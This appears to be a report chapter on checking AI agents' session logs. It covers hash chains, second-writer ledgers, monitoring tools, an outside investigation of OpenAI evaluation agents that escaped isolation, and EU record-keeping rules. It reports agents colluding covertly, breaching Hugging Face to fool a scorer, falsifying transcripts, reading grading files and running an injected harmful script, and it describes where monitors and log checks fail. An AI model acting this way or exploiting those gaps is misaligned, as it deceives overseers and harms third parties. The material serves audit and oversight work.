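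## Whether an agent's log can be trusted

An investigator who obtains an agent's session log still has to decide how much to trust it, since the harness usually wrote it. Dai and colleagues searched the source code of 16 agent frameworks, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, for a record that an outsider could check without trusting the harness. They found none, and in all 16 the harness was the only writer. Three frameworks kept a log that the harness only added to, and the other 13 kept no such log for audit purposes.

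A language model read the code and had to quote a file and line for every verdict. A model from another company agreed on 15 of the 16 and also found no independent record. People checked some of the first model's other judgements about the frameworks, but not this one. The sample omits Claude Code, which has no suitable public source code, and includes four projects with almost no recent activity. The finding covers only what the frameworks provide, and an operator can add a second system that writes records, like the mail gateway in the email example.

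### Replies missing from SWE-agent's logs

SWE-agent, a widely used research harness for coding, accepts one tool call per turn. If the model sends three calls in one reply, SWE-agent rejects the reply and prompts it for a single call. The saved log omits both the reply and the rejection. The same happens when a call includes an argument that SWE-agent rejects. Dai and colleagues ran SWE-agent unmodified with GPT-5.5 and found that the logs of 19 out of 28 runs lacked tool calls the model had made, even though nobody had tampered with the logs.

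In total, 37 of the model's 412 tool calls (9%) were missing from the log. SWE-agent did not carry out the calls it rejected, so a log without them can still accurately record what SWE-agent did to the files. But an auditor may also need to know what the model tried to do. If a model called a tool to delete a database in the same reply as two harmless calls, SWE-agent would reject all three and the log would not show the attempt.

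How often this happens depends on the model. By a slightly stricter count, 15 of the 28 SWE-agent logs with GPT-5.5 would mislead a reader, compared with 12 of 28 with DeepSeek V4 Pro and 4 of 28 with Claude Sonnet 5. For example, GPT-5.5 tends to add a time limit to its calls, which SWE-agent rejects. An operator who switches models could therefore make the log less complete without changing the harness.

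Dai and colleagues compared 365 unaltered logs from five harnesses with an outside record. They found 33 that would mislead a reader, 31 of them from SWE-agent. A reader with only the log could not have told which logs were misleading.

### Hash chains and signatures

Software can protect a log with a hash chain, a signature or both. A hash is a short code that changes whenever the text does. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to find two texts that have the same code.

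In a hash chain, each log entry contains the hash of the entry before it. Suppose a log has three entries: the agent reads a customer's record, drafts an email and sends it. If someone later edits the second entry, its hash will no longer match the one stored in the third. Anyone can find the break by recalculating the hashes.

As in the email example, someone who controls the whole file could change an entry and recalculate every later hash without being detected, unless an outsider holds an earlier copy. The outsider needs only the latest hash, because a change to any entry up to that point would produce a different one. A public timestamping service can also certify that the hash existed at a certain time.

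The writer of a log can add a digital signature, computed from the log with a secret key. The writer publishes a matching public key, which anyone can use to check the signature against the log. A valid signature shows that someone with the secret key signed exactly this text, but it doesn't stop that person from signing a different version later.

Nian and colleagues rank logs by their protection: none, append-only (nobody can delete or reorder entries), hash-chained, and signed. In their tests, checking each action before it ran and writing a tamper-evident record of it added a median delay of only 8.3 milliseconds.

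All these methods protect an entry only after the harness has written it. *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) describes a method that protects entries written before an attacker captures the machine. In a message quoted by Travis H. (2006), in *Interesting bit of a quote*, Kelsey cautioned that such logs "only work if the logging machine is honest when the logs are written". Crosby and Wallach, in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, do not trust the logger, and have auditors challenge it to prove that earlier events are still in the log. But in their design separate clients send the events to the logger, whereas an agent's harness both produces and records the events.

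Dai and colleagues tested this limit on aider, another coding harness. They added a hash chain to its log, then made aider falsify the log as it ran. In 14 runs, aider left out a reply from the model. In another 14, it added a closing paragraph that the model had never written, reporting that every test had passed. The hash chain verified on all 28 runs because nobody had changed an entry after aider wrote it. The missing replies had never entered the chain. Zhao and colleagues proved that, because of such omissions, an agent's log alone cannot support a claim about all its actions. Dai and colleagues falsified these logs deliberately, but investigators of the OpenAI incident also had to deal with falsified transcripts.

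A hash chain is still useful. If a customer complains about an email a month after the agent sent it, the operator may be tempted to edit the log. An outsider who has held the final hash since the day of the email could detect such an edit.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for authorised parties to be able to reconstruct and verify what an agent did, and advises deployers to make their logs tamper-evident. Even if a deployer followed that advice by keeping a signed log that only the harness writes to, an auditor still could not verify that the log was complete.

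### What readers can tell from a log

Researchers who study large collections of logs often use a model to read them, and an auditor might do the same. Dai and colleagues tested how well models can judge a log. They ran Claude Sonnet 5 in five coding harnesses, twice on each of fourteen tasks with a seven-minute limit, which gave 140 primary runs. Eight tasks recreated failures from real production systems, and six came from SWE-bench Verified, a public set of software problems.

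Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro served as examiners. For each run, an examiner received the harness's log and two items that the harness had not written: the output of the failing test before the run and the code changes at the end. It had to list the agent's steps, name the software fault, and quote its evidence. In separate sessions, it had to judge whether someone had altered a log. Human annotators repeated several parts of the experiment on samples.

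Examiners who had the log usually named the fault correctly. Sonnet did so in 91% of runs, DeepSeek in 81% and Gemini in 74%. With only the final code, none of them did so in more than 17%. Five people each read one log per task, and a majority named the fault in 11 of the 14 tasks. The log accounts for only part of the examiners' success, since Sonnet still named the fault in 64% of runs when given only the test output and the code changes.

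The examiners overestimated how well their evidence was corroborated. Dai and colleagues used a fixed rule to label each quoted passage by its author. Gemini classed 96% of its quotations as resting on something other than the agent's own words, but only 41% did under the rule. The figures were 94% and 48% for DeepSeek, and 87% and 69% for Sonnet. Even the lower figures include tool output that the harness itself recorded. Only 16% to 22% of quotations came from the two items written outside the harness. An auditor who uses a model judge should therefore check who wrote each passage the judge cites, and not rely on its opinion that the evidence is independent.

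To test whether examiners notice tampering, the researchers copied 115 logs and removed, rewrote or added one entry in each copy. A rewrite might, for example, change a failed test to a pass. No examiner saw a log and its altered copy in the same session.

| Reader | Altered copies flagged | Clean originals flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
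| Three people per copy, by majority | 37% | 10% |

Sonnet was the best at telling altered logs from clean ones, but it still missed half of the alterations. Gemini caught more of them but also wrongly flagged clean logs much more often. If an auditor had 1,000 logs, 20 of them altered, then at these rates Sonnet would flag about 10 altered logs and 51 clean ones, while Gemini would flag about 17 altered logs and 409 clean ones.

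These results apply to careful tampering. The researchers kept improving the tampering script until Sonnet, shown both copies side by side, could no longer pick the altered one significantly more often than chance. Clumsier changes would probably be easier to spot.

Omissions are especially hard to notice. The researchers also asked two examiners directly whether the falsified aider logs were faithful accounts. Sonnet doubted all 14 logs with the invented paragraph, which reported a test run whose output appeared nowhere in the log. It doubted 7 of the 14 logs with a missing reply, but also 5 of 13 honest logs. DeepSeek doubted 8 of the logs with a missing reply and 11 of 14 honest ones, so its doubts did not help identify the omissions. The wording of the question also mattered, since when asked only what had happened in the run, Sonnet quoted the invented paragraph as the agent's own report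 in all 14 cases.

### How a second writer works

Dai and colleagues built a second writer for coding agents that records both the harness's exchanges with the model and its actions on the computer. It works in four steps:

1. A proxy, a program that relays traffic, sits between the harness and the model provider. It stores every request and every reply.
2. On the computer where the agent works, the second writer records each process that starts and each file that changes. A later version also records each process's exit code, a number that indicates whether the process succeeded.
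3. These records go into a ledger outside the harness. The ledger has its own hash chain, and a public service timestamps the latest hash.
4. After the run, software splits the harness's log into units, such as a passage of the model's text, the arguments of a tool call or a tool's output. It looks for each of these units in the ledger, and for each message in the ledger it looks for a match in the log.

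In financial auditing terms, this tests both occurrence and completeness. The harness left out any message that appears only in the ledger, and fabricated or changed any entry that appears only in the log. A rewritten entry can cause both mismatches, because the log lacks the original wording and the ledger lacks the new wording.

Some mismatches have harmless causes. Cline, one of the five harnesses, keeps some long files in shortened form. A harness may also never send the last tool output of a run to the model, in which case the proxy has no copy of it. The researchers therefore exempted certain kinds of entry from the check for invented or changed text. They defined the exemptions by the structure of the log, not by an entry's wording, because a harness designed to falsify its log could copy any wording that the check was known to ignore.

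The proxy would not be enough by itself to verify the log. In one experiment, the researchers had a harness change a failed test result to a pass before the model or the log received it. The model's next request contained the false result, so the proxy's copy agreed with the log, but the exit code still showed the failure. Comparing exit codes with the log detected the false result in all 11 runs where it occurred and gave no false alarms in 14 runs with accurately reported results.

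The right environment record to compare with an agent's log depends on the agent's work. When an agent sends email through an online service, an exit code on its own computer can't show what the recipient received, so the mail gateway's log is the better second record.

### How many alterations it caught

The comparison found every missing reply and every invented paragraph in the 28 falsified aider runs. The researchers knew in advance what was false in those logs, so they also tested the method on logs it had not been designed around.

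The most convincing test used GPT-5.5 with three of the harnesses. Dai and colleagues fixed all the matching rules and exemptions before the first run. The checks found 64 of 66 alterations: all 19 invented entries, 16 of 17 rewritten ones and 29 of 30 omissions. The reverse check, which looks for log entries missing from the ledger, raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs. The search for ledger entries missing from the log correctly flagged 15 of those logs, because SWE-agent had left out tool calls.

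A check that never flags anything would also have no false alarms, so the researchers tested whether the reverse check could detect a mismatch. They compared 199 clean logs with ledgers from runs of different tasks, and the check flagged every one. The 84 logs that produced no false alarms are still a small sample, drawn from just fourteen tasks. If they were a random sample, an auditor could say with 95% confidence only that the false-alarm rate was below about 3.5%. When the researchers later applied the same rules to the other two harnesses, the reverse check flagged none of 56 clean logs, and the two checks together found 52 of 56 alterations.

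An earlier test used 115 altered logs from runs with DeepSeek V4 Pro, covering all five harnesses. The checks found 109 of the alterations: all 28 rewritten entries, 38 of 43 invented ones and 43 of 44 omissions. The false-alarm rate is less certain. The reverse check flagged 37 of the 115 clean originals when it used only the exemptions that the researchers had named before reading these logs, and one when it also used the exemptions they added afterwards.

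Most of the 37 false alarms were caused by a final tool output that never went back to the model. The rules for the later test were fixed in advance, so it is good evidence that the added exemptions work beyond the earlier logs. But an auditor who encounters a new log format should expect many false alarms until someone has worked out which entries that harness normally writes itself.

Deliberate attempts to get false entries past the checks exposed one weakness, which the researchers then repaired.

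### What agreement between the records does not prove

If the log and the ledger agree, the harness has probably recorded the model's words correctly, but those words may still be false. For example, if an agent falsely claimed to have reviewed every file, both records would contain that claim.

The ledger also has gaps. If a harness changes the final tool output of a run, the second writer has only the exit code to compare it with. In the GPT-5.5 test, the one rewritten entry that the checks missed was a final tool output. The second writer also records only what the harness passed to the model, not what the user typed, so a harness could invent an instruction or an approval from the user.

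The method also depends on the operator being honest. For the GPT-5.5 test, Dai and colleagues confined the harness so that it couldn't alter the ledger and could reach the model only through the proxy. But the operator runs the whole system and could rewrite the ledger. An external auditor needs a record that the operator can't change, and the model provider may have one. The researchers retrieved the provider's copies of all 708 model calls in the GPT-5.5 test, and the copies matched the ledger exactly. In the later runs with the other two harnesses, the provider returned copies of only 426 of 584 calls.

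The provider's copies cover the model's side of the work, but not the processes and files on the operator's computer. They are also available only while the provider keeps them, and under some contracts it keeps none. An auditor who may need them should ask the operator to request them as soon as a dispute begins.

Finally, the tests covered short coding tasks with one operator. Agents now often work for hours, and several may share a job. In a long session, a harness may pass work to another agent or summarise earlier messages to save space, and either could produce innocent mismatches that are rare in a seven-minute run.

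### Recording what programs do

Other tools observe agents through the operating system. *AgentSpy* runs an agent in a virtual machine and records the network traffic and system calls of the agent and every program it starts. System calls are requests that a program makes to the operating system, for example to open a file or connect to a server. In one of its examples, the session log contains a single command, which ran a script successfully. The system calls show that the script opened the user's private keys and connected to an outside server.

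*AgentSpy* examined 88 combinations of task and model in which all three runs had passed every test. It found activity unrelated to the task in 18% of them. In 7%, the agent had read the files used to grade its work. All the cases of reading grading files involved one model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, so the 7% is a poor guide to other agents. Whether activity is unrelated is also a matter of judgement. One flagged agent had searched the web while checking whether citations were genuine, which many users would consider sensible.

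In a separate test, the agent received instructions that directed it to a harmful script, and it ran the script in 18 of 25 runs. *AgentSpy* detected 14 of these cases and raised no alarms on the 32 runs without harmful behaviour. In the four cases it missed, the script had added an outside address to a project's settings. The rules allowed this because the agent had permission to write to the folder containing the settings. An auditor therefore needs both a record of an action and a rule that identifies it as a violation. Both experiments used only the Codex harness. The monitoring caused no significant slowdown, but ten runs per condition were enough to detect only a large one.

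System calls show what a program did, but not what the model asked for. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) therefore captures the model's messages on the same machine and links them to the system calls. It uses three clues: whether the agent started the program, whether the action followed a reply within a fraction of a second, and whether a filename, web address or command appears in both. The tool made three coding tasks take 2.9% longer on average. The links are inferences, so the tool could link unrelated actions that happen at nearly the same moment. Zheng and colleagues also did not test the harness's own log against their record in both directions; Dai and colleagues added that test.

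These tools require trust in the operating system and in whoever administers it. *Agent-Warden* (2026) tracks an agent's processes and files. It treats the agent framework as untrusted but assumes that the kernel, the core of the operating system, is sound and that the agent has not gained control of it. A dishonest operator could switch off the monitor or edit its output, so an external auditor faces the same problem as with the ledger.

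### Storage and privacy

Keeping a second record takes little time or space. In the GPT-5.5 test, the ledger needed to hold 1.08 times as much data as the logs it checked. In practice it took up 2.78 times as much, because two harnesses rewrote their whole log at every step and Dai and colleagues kept each version. The proxy added about one millisecond to each model call.

Privacy is a greater concern, because a proxy that stores every prompt and reply creates another copy of any customer records, source code and passwords they contain. Nian and colleagues treat privacy as a constraint on how an auditor may collect, keep and redact evidence. Zhao and colleagues recommend that a second writer keep only the fields that the decision rule needs, with limits on access and retention. For instance, to check that someone approved each email, the gateway can store the recipient, the time and a hash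 of the attachment instead of the attachment itself.

Finding omissions and invented entries requires more data, because the auditor must compare the messages themselves. The second writer could store a hash of each message instead of the text. The auditor could then tell that a message was missing from the log, but not what it contained.

*NovaFabric* (2026) proposes that before operators share a record with an auditor, they remove secrets from it and sign a statement of what they removed. The signature makes the operator answerable for each deletion, but it doesn't show that the deleted text was secret. Someone the operator doesn't control would have to read at least a sample of the deleted passages to check that.

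## Investigations of incidents inside a company

Some facts about an incident, such as the agents' instructions and reasoning, can be found only in a company's internal records. Outsiders rarely see these records, but after the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI let three outside researchers read many of them at its offices. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes the incident and the terms on which they studied it. Wijk and Cotra work at METR. Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, and was under contract to METR.

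The agents were part of an internal OpenAI evaluation, not a customer product. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark in which models try to exploit weaknesses in software, with some safeguards off so that it could measure the models' full ability. Each "agent" was one run of a model on one task. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but they found a way to leave each other messages on an internal server, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The other 5% or so ran GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available with more safeguards.

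### The terms of access

The investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI had planned a single visit, which ended on 31 July, but invited them back for 5–6 August and 15–16 August.

OpenAI set the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the benchmark contributed. OpenAI had asked for the last question. Everything else was out of scope, including how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and how well OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation had worked. The investigators also could not examine the agents' compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, which happened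 after 13 July.

The investigators received 1.2 million entries from the agents' main message board, which amounted to more than 70,000 messages and files. They also received about 1,300 transcripts, which were session logs that included the models' unedited reasoning. They spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they had to request any further data.

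They also could not run the research model. In its public statement on the incident, OpenAI (2026) said it had deactivated and encrypted this model and restricted research access to it. METR took no payment for the investigation but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report except a general description of the scope and terms. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, whereas the private version had more than 100.

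### How the findings changed

On the first visit, the investigators started with about 80 transcripts and 150,000 message board entries. They asked for more and received about 200 further transcripts and then, late on the last day, the full set of board entries. In their first draft, they wrote that they could not draw confident conclusions.

OpenAI had selected these transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. Transcripts selected this way help an investigator reconstruct an attack, but they can't show what share of agents joined in, because the search was less likely to pick up agents that stayed out.

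On the second visit, the investigators measured how much was missing. They drew 100 random messages from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators found the transcripts for only three of them. OpenAI repeated the test with around 300 such messages and estimated that the transcripts contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

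For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple text search for agents that had used the board. In a new sample of 100 messages, the investigators traced 93 to the exact action that produced them, identified a likely author for six more, and found no author for one. If all 99 identifications are right, then with 95% confidence, agents missing from the transcripts wrote fewer than about 4.7% of the messages. But many transcripts had gaps, so Wijk and colleagues estimated that the transcripts covered slightly over 90% of activity on the board.

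This is a completeness test like the one in financial auditing, with the board as the second record. The test can't detect an agent that attacked Hugging Face without using the board. OpenAI also supplied both records, so the test is better at finding accidental gaps than deliberate ones. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and the investigators noticed no sign of redaction.

The extra data also changed the investigators' interpretation. They had taken "PHASEONE", a term that appeared often on the board, for a stage in a joint project, and learned only on the third visit that it was an agent's name. After the second visit, they were very unsure how sophisticated the agents' coordination was. On the third visit, they discovered that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts. By contrast, OpenAI states in its technical report that no tampering it observed affected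 the logs its graders and monitors use. Both statements could be true if the graders and monitors use a different record from those transcripts, but neither report establishes whether they do.

### What the access revealed

About 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI said the models were trying to obtain test solutions from Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had worked out how to produce the answers within hours of starting the board. However, the agents believed that an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained each answer. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this scorer worked so that they could deceive it. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check.

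The difference matters for prevention. A company that thought its agents were trying to get the answers might protect the answers better, but that would do little to stop agents that already had them and were trying to fool a grader.

The investigators also found far more organisation than the first public accounts had described. While one agent was active, it sent about 10% of all the assignments on the board. Nine of 30 randomly sampled agents (30%, with a margin of error of about 16 percentage points) had received work that originated with it. To gain information for the others, some agents ran experiments that could ruin their own chance of passing. Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway. The investigators searched for agents that thought of warning a human and found between three and six, none of which gave a warning.

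OpenAI published its technical report on the same day, 26 August. The commentator thezvi (2026) wrote in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* that OpenAI's report mostly confirmed what people already knew and that the outside investigation was much more revealing.

### An OpenAI model as the main reader

Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. It searched all the transcripts for twelve kinds of behaviour and produced more than a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators did not have time to read much of the final results for three of the twelve searches.

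They caught the model making serious mistakes. It left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and it invented differences between two sets of transcripts. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and once summarised a plainly deceptive act without making the deception clear. Wijk called the model "very credulous", according to *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* in The Indian Express.

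GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues found no specific case of it lying in its analysis, but were not confident that they would have noticed. A model from another company would have been a useful check, at least on a sample.

The findings depend on GPT-5.6 Sol to different degrees. A text search was enough to identify the agents that had used the board. The figure of 700 attackers comes from the model's classification of what each agent did. The examples of agents' reasoning depend on the model most, because it selected most of the passages the investigators read.

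The investigators also had to reconstruct the order of events, because the transcripts contained no times for individual actions. They estimated these times from the moments when an agent looked up the time. In a test on about 139,000 known times, the median error was 12 seconds, but a few estimates were off by hours. OpenAI supplied the true times of 20 actions as a further check.

### OpenAI's account and Hugging Face's evidence

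OpenAI's technical report covers a longer period than the outside investigation and describes warnings the company missed. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, staff traced a security alert to an ExploitGym evaluation, but the people on call advised that there was no need to stop it. The report also covers the later attack on OpenAI's own systems.

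These admissions are fairly credible because they count against OpenAI. However, the investigators' scope did not include checking OpenAI's report, and they did not see it before publication. The two reports disagree on some details. For example, Wijk and colleagues write that an agent found two working Hugging Face credentials on 10 July, while OpenAI reports 14.

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, pointed out that OpenAI's report also leaves out the prompt it gave the agents. The outside investigators summarise the prompt, in which OpenAI told each agent to use only one specified weakness and warned that any other approach would fail. Readers can therefore tell that the agents were breaking an explicit rule, but not how the rule was worded.

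Hugging Face had evidence that was not written by OpenAI. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, Hugging Face reported more than 17,000 recorded events and said it did not know which model was responsible. Its later timeline, quoted at length in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. Hugging Face reconstructed these actions from logs recovered from an outside machine the agents had used, and compared them with its own platform logs. Only the platform logs are strictly an independent record, because the agents controlled the machine that the recovered logs came from.

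The companies' records agree on some important points. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack. Hugging Face reported shutting the agents out on 13 July, and the transcripts show agents losing access that day. This agreement is strong evidence because OpenAI could not have edited Hugging Face's platform logs.

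Hugging Face was less able to explain the attack. It reasonably inferred that the agents wanted to steal test solutions, because the only customer content they had accessed was five datasets that seemed related to such tests. The agents' written reasoning suggested that their motive concerned the scorer instead. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary published with the technical report, OpenAI also acknowledges that many agents were still continuing the attack days after they had found the right answer, because of what they believed about the scorer.

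### How independent was the investigation?

OpenAI calls the work an independent investigation. Critics object that OpenAI, the company under investigation, chose the dates, limited the questions, supplied the evidence and could redact the report. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI dictated the terms and that the full story may not have come out yet.

The day before METR agreed terms with OpenAI, it published a post setting out what a thorough investigation would require. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises the post. The table compares those requirements with the access the investigators received.

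| METR's proposal | Access in the OpenAI investigation |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol only |
| Read complete transcripts or reconstruct the incident | Transcripts covering slightly over 90% of activity on the main board |
| Interview staff | Nine researchers in some depth |
| Search the training data for similar behaviour | None, as causes in training were out of scope |
| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on the premises |

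The investigators' position on redactions is stronger than the critics suggest. They state at the start of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They marked many of the cuts and paraphrased reasoning they could not quote. Readers have to take their word for the opening statement, but the investigators would risk their reputations if it were false.

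The statement means that OpenAI did not remove important evidence for the investigators' answers, but the limits on scope kept the investigators from asking some of the most important questions. For instance, the public can't learn from their report whether OpenAI should have stopped the evaluations in June, and has only OpenAI's own account on that question.

Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected their judgement calls in drafting and editing, though they stand by their conclusions. An auditor who depends on a company's goodwill for the next investigation has a reason to word criticism gently, even if the company never asks them to.

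The investigation was an external examination on terms set largely by OpenAI. It was less independent than people expect a financial audit or an air-crash inquiry to be. But without it, outsiders would have had no transcripts, no count of the agents involved and a less accurate explanation of why they acted as they did. OpenAI also expanded access when the investigators showed that the data were incomplete, which a company interested only in publicity would have had little reason to do.

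METR has since begun investigating incidents at Anthropic, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* in Tom's Guide. Anthropic also grants access voluntarily, although both companies have promised to admit outside evaluators more regularly.

### Incidents that companies disclose themselves

Most incidents never get an outside investigation, and the public knows of them only from what companies disclose. By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026).

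One confirmed case can contradict a company's claim that its agents never act outside their permissions, and other companies can use published cases to decide what to look for in their own logs. But the company that investigates decides what counts as a case and how much detail to give, and outsiders usually can't check either decision.

Disclosure may also come late. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal, and the Australian government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". A count of known incidents made in August would have missed this one, so counts for recent months may be too low.

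To judge a delay, an auditor needs to know when the incident happened, when the company discovered it, and when it told the people affected. In the Hugging Face case, agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers on 11 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, connected it to the attack on 20 July and told Hugging Face the same day. Most of that delay occurred because OpenAI failed to detect the activity sooner. A delay of months could have the same cause, or the company could have known and kept quiet. The two problems call for different remedies.

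### The missing denominator

Readers can't calculate an incident rate from a list of incidents unless they also know how much the agents were used. A list of 19 cases would mean about one published case per 53,000 sessions if it covered one million sessions, but about one per 53 million if it covered one billion.

The actual number of incidents is also uncertain. If a company discovered half of its incidents and published half of those, 19 published cases would mean 76 actual ones. A company that monitors its agents closely and publishes every incident it finds will therefore have a longer list than a careless or secretive competitor with the same agents, so ranking companies by the number of published cases would penalize close monitoring and disclosure.

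Changes over time are just as hard to interpret. Codex's weekly users grew fivefold in the first half of 2026, so if incidents had doubled over the same period, the rate per user would have fallen by more than half. Published cases can also rise because detection improves. After the July attack, OpenAI searched millions of past runs for similar behaviour, and a search on that scale will probably find old cases that nobody had noticed.

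Incident lists also mix events of very different sizes. The Hugging Face attack counts as one incident, though about 700 agents took part. According to The Decoder, METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026 documented 44 incidents across several companies, but that total doesn't show how often agents misbehave either.

Even with a detailed investigation, the rate depends on which agents are counted. Wijk and colleagues report that OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents in these experiments, but OpenAI redacted some of the quantitative details, so the last row of the table assumes a total between 20,000 and 90,000.

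| Agents counted | Number | Share that joined the attack |
|---|---|---|
| On the board for at least four hours before the attack | 533 | Over 90% |
| Used the board at any time in the period | About 1,200 | About 58% |
| Launched in the experiments | Tens of thousands | About 0.8% to 3.5% |

The first row is relevant to how agents behave once they are in contact with others planning an attack. The last row is closer to the risk involved in starting such an experiment, but it leaves out any agents that attacked without using the board. It also treats all runs alike, although some had budgets for several days of work. OpenAI found that agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to join the board.

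None of these rates applies to OpenAI's customers. The evaluation's tasks made misbehaviour more likely. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Customers' agents also run with safeguards that were off in the evaluation. OpenAI reports that its production harness and instructions can make agents more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in the same kind of test, but the rate that remains depends on the starting rate. A hundredfold reduction would leave one run in 2,000 if the starting rate were 5%, and one in 20,000 if it were 0.5%.

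## Rules on keeping records and opening them to auditors

OpenAI voluntarily let outsiders read its agents' transcripts, largely on its own terms. A law can go further and require a company to keep records, report incidents, or let outsiders inspect its records. A company can meet one of these requirements without meeting the others. It can keep every session log for years without showing them to anyone, or report an incident in two paragraphs without attaching a log. It can also open its files to an inspector even though it deleted the relevant logs after 30 days.

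### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act's rules on logs apply to high-risk AI systems, which are those that are safety components of certain regulated products or have a use listed in the Act's Annex III. According to the National Law Review, these uses include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. An agent that interviews job applicants would therefore normally be high-risk, but one that writes code or emails documents to a firm's lawyer normally would not, however autonomous it is.

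The Act gives separate duties to the company that sells a system under its own name (the "provider") and to the operator (the "deployer"). The table calls the seller the "vendor" because a different company may run the underlying model.

| Article | Who must act | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Vendor | Build the system so that it can log events automatically |
| 19 | Vendor | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
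| 21 | Vendor | Give authorities the logs it controls, on a reasoned request |
| 26 | Operator | Monitor the system, keep the logs it controls for at least six months, report serious incidents |
| 72 | Vendor | Collect and analyse data on the system's performance after sale |
| 73 | Vendor | Report serious incidents, normally within 15 days |

The European Commission's text of *Article 12* gives purposes for the logs, such as identifying risks and monitoring the system, but it sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification systems. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match, and who verified the result. The vendor of a hiring agent has no such list and must work out which events to log.

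*Article 19* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires vendors to keep logs for at least six months, and *Article 26* (European Commission) requires the same of operators. Other laws, especially on data protection, can override this minimum. Both articles cover only logs under the company's control. If a model provider has agreed by contract to store nothing, the operator's copy may be the only one. Claude Code deletes local transcripts after 30 days by default, so an operator who used it for a high-risk purpose would have to change that setting or keep copies elsewhere.

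Monitoring after sale is a broader duty than keeping logs. According to the law firm CMS, vendors must collect performance data throughout a system's lifetime and, where relevant, analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems. This could matter for agents that hand work to each other. But the vendor does the analysis, and the Act doesn't require it to publish the underlying sessions.

The European Commission's text of *Article 73* requires a vendor to report a serious incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it. The limit is 10 days for a death, and 2 days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A first report may be incomplete. The vendor must then investigate, and it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later search for causes, because an ordinary software update might destroy evidence.

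### Dates and exemptions

None of the duties to keep logs applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The main reasons it gives are delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities.

Many systems will be exempt even after those dates. If a vendor lawfully sells a hiring agent in the EU in November 2027, the Act's high-risk rules won't apply to that agent unless its design changes significantly from December onwards. The exemption covers every unit of the same type and model, including units sold years later. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. Vendors often replace the AI model underlying an agent, so how many agents stay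 exempt will depend largely on whether regulators treat a new AI model in an old harness as a significant change.

It is less clear when vendors must start reporting incidents. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives 2 August 2026, because the amendment didn't postpone that article. However, only vendors of high-risk systems have to report, and the rules that classify a system as high-risk don't apply until the later dates, so probably no vendor has to report under Article 73 before then.

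Providers of the most powerful models, those classed as general-purpose models with systemic risk, have a separate duty to notify authorities of serious incidents under Article 55, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. That part of the Act has applied since 2 August 2025, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*. A model provider may therefore have to report an incident involving an agent even if the agent isn't high-risk.

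### Who may demand the logs

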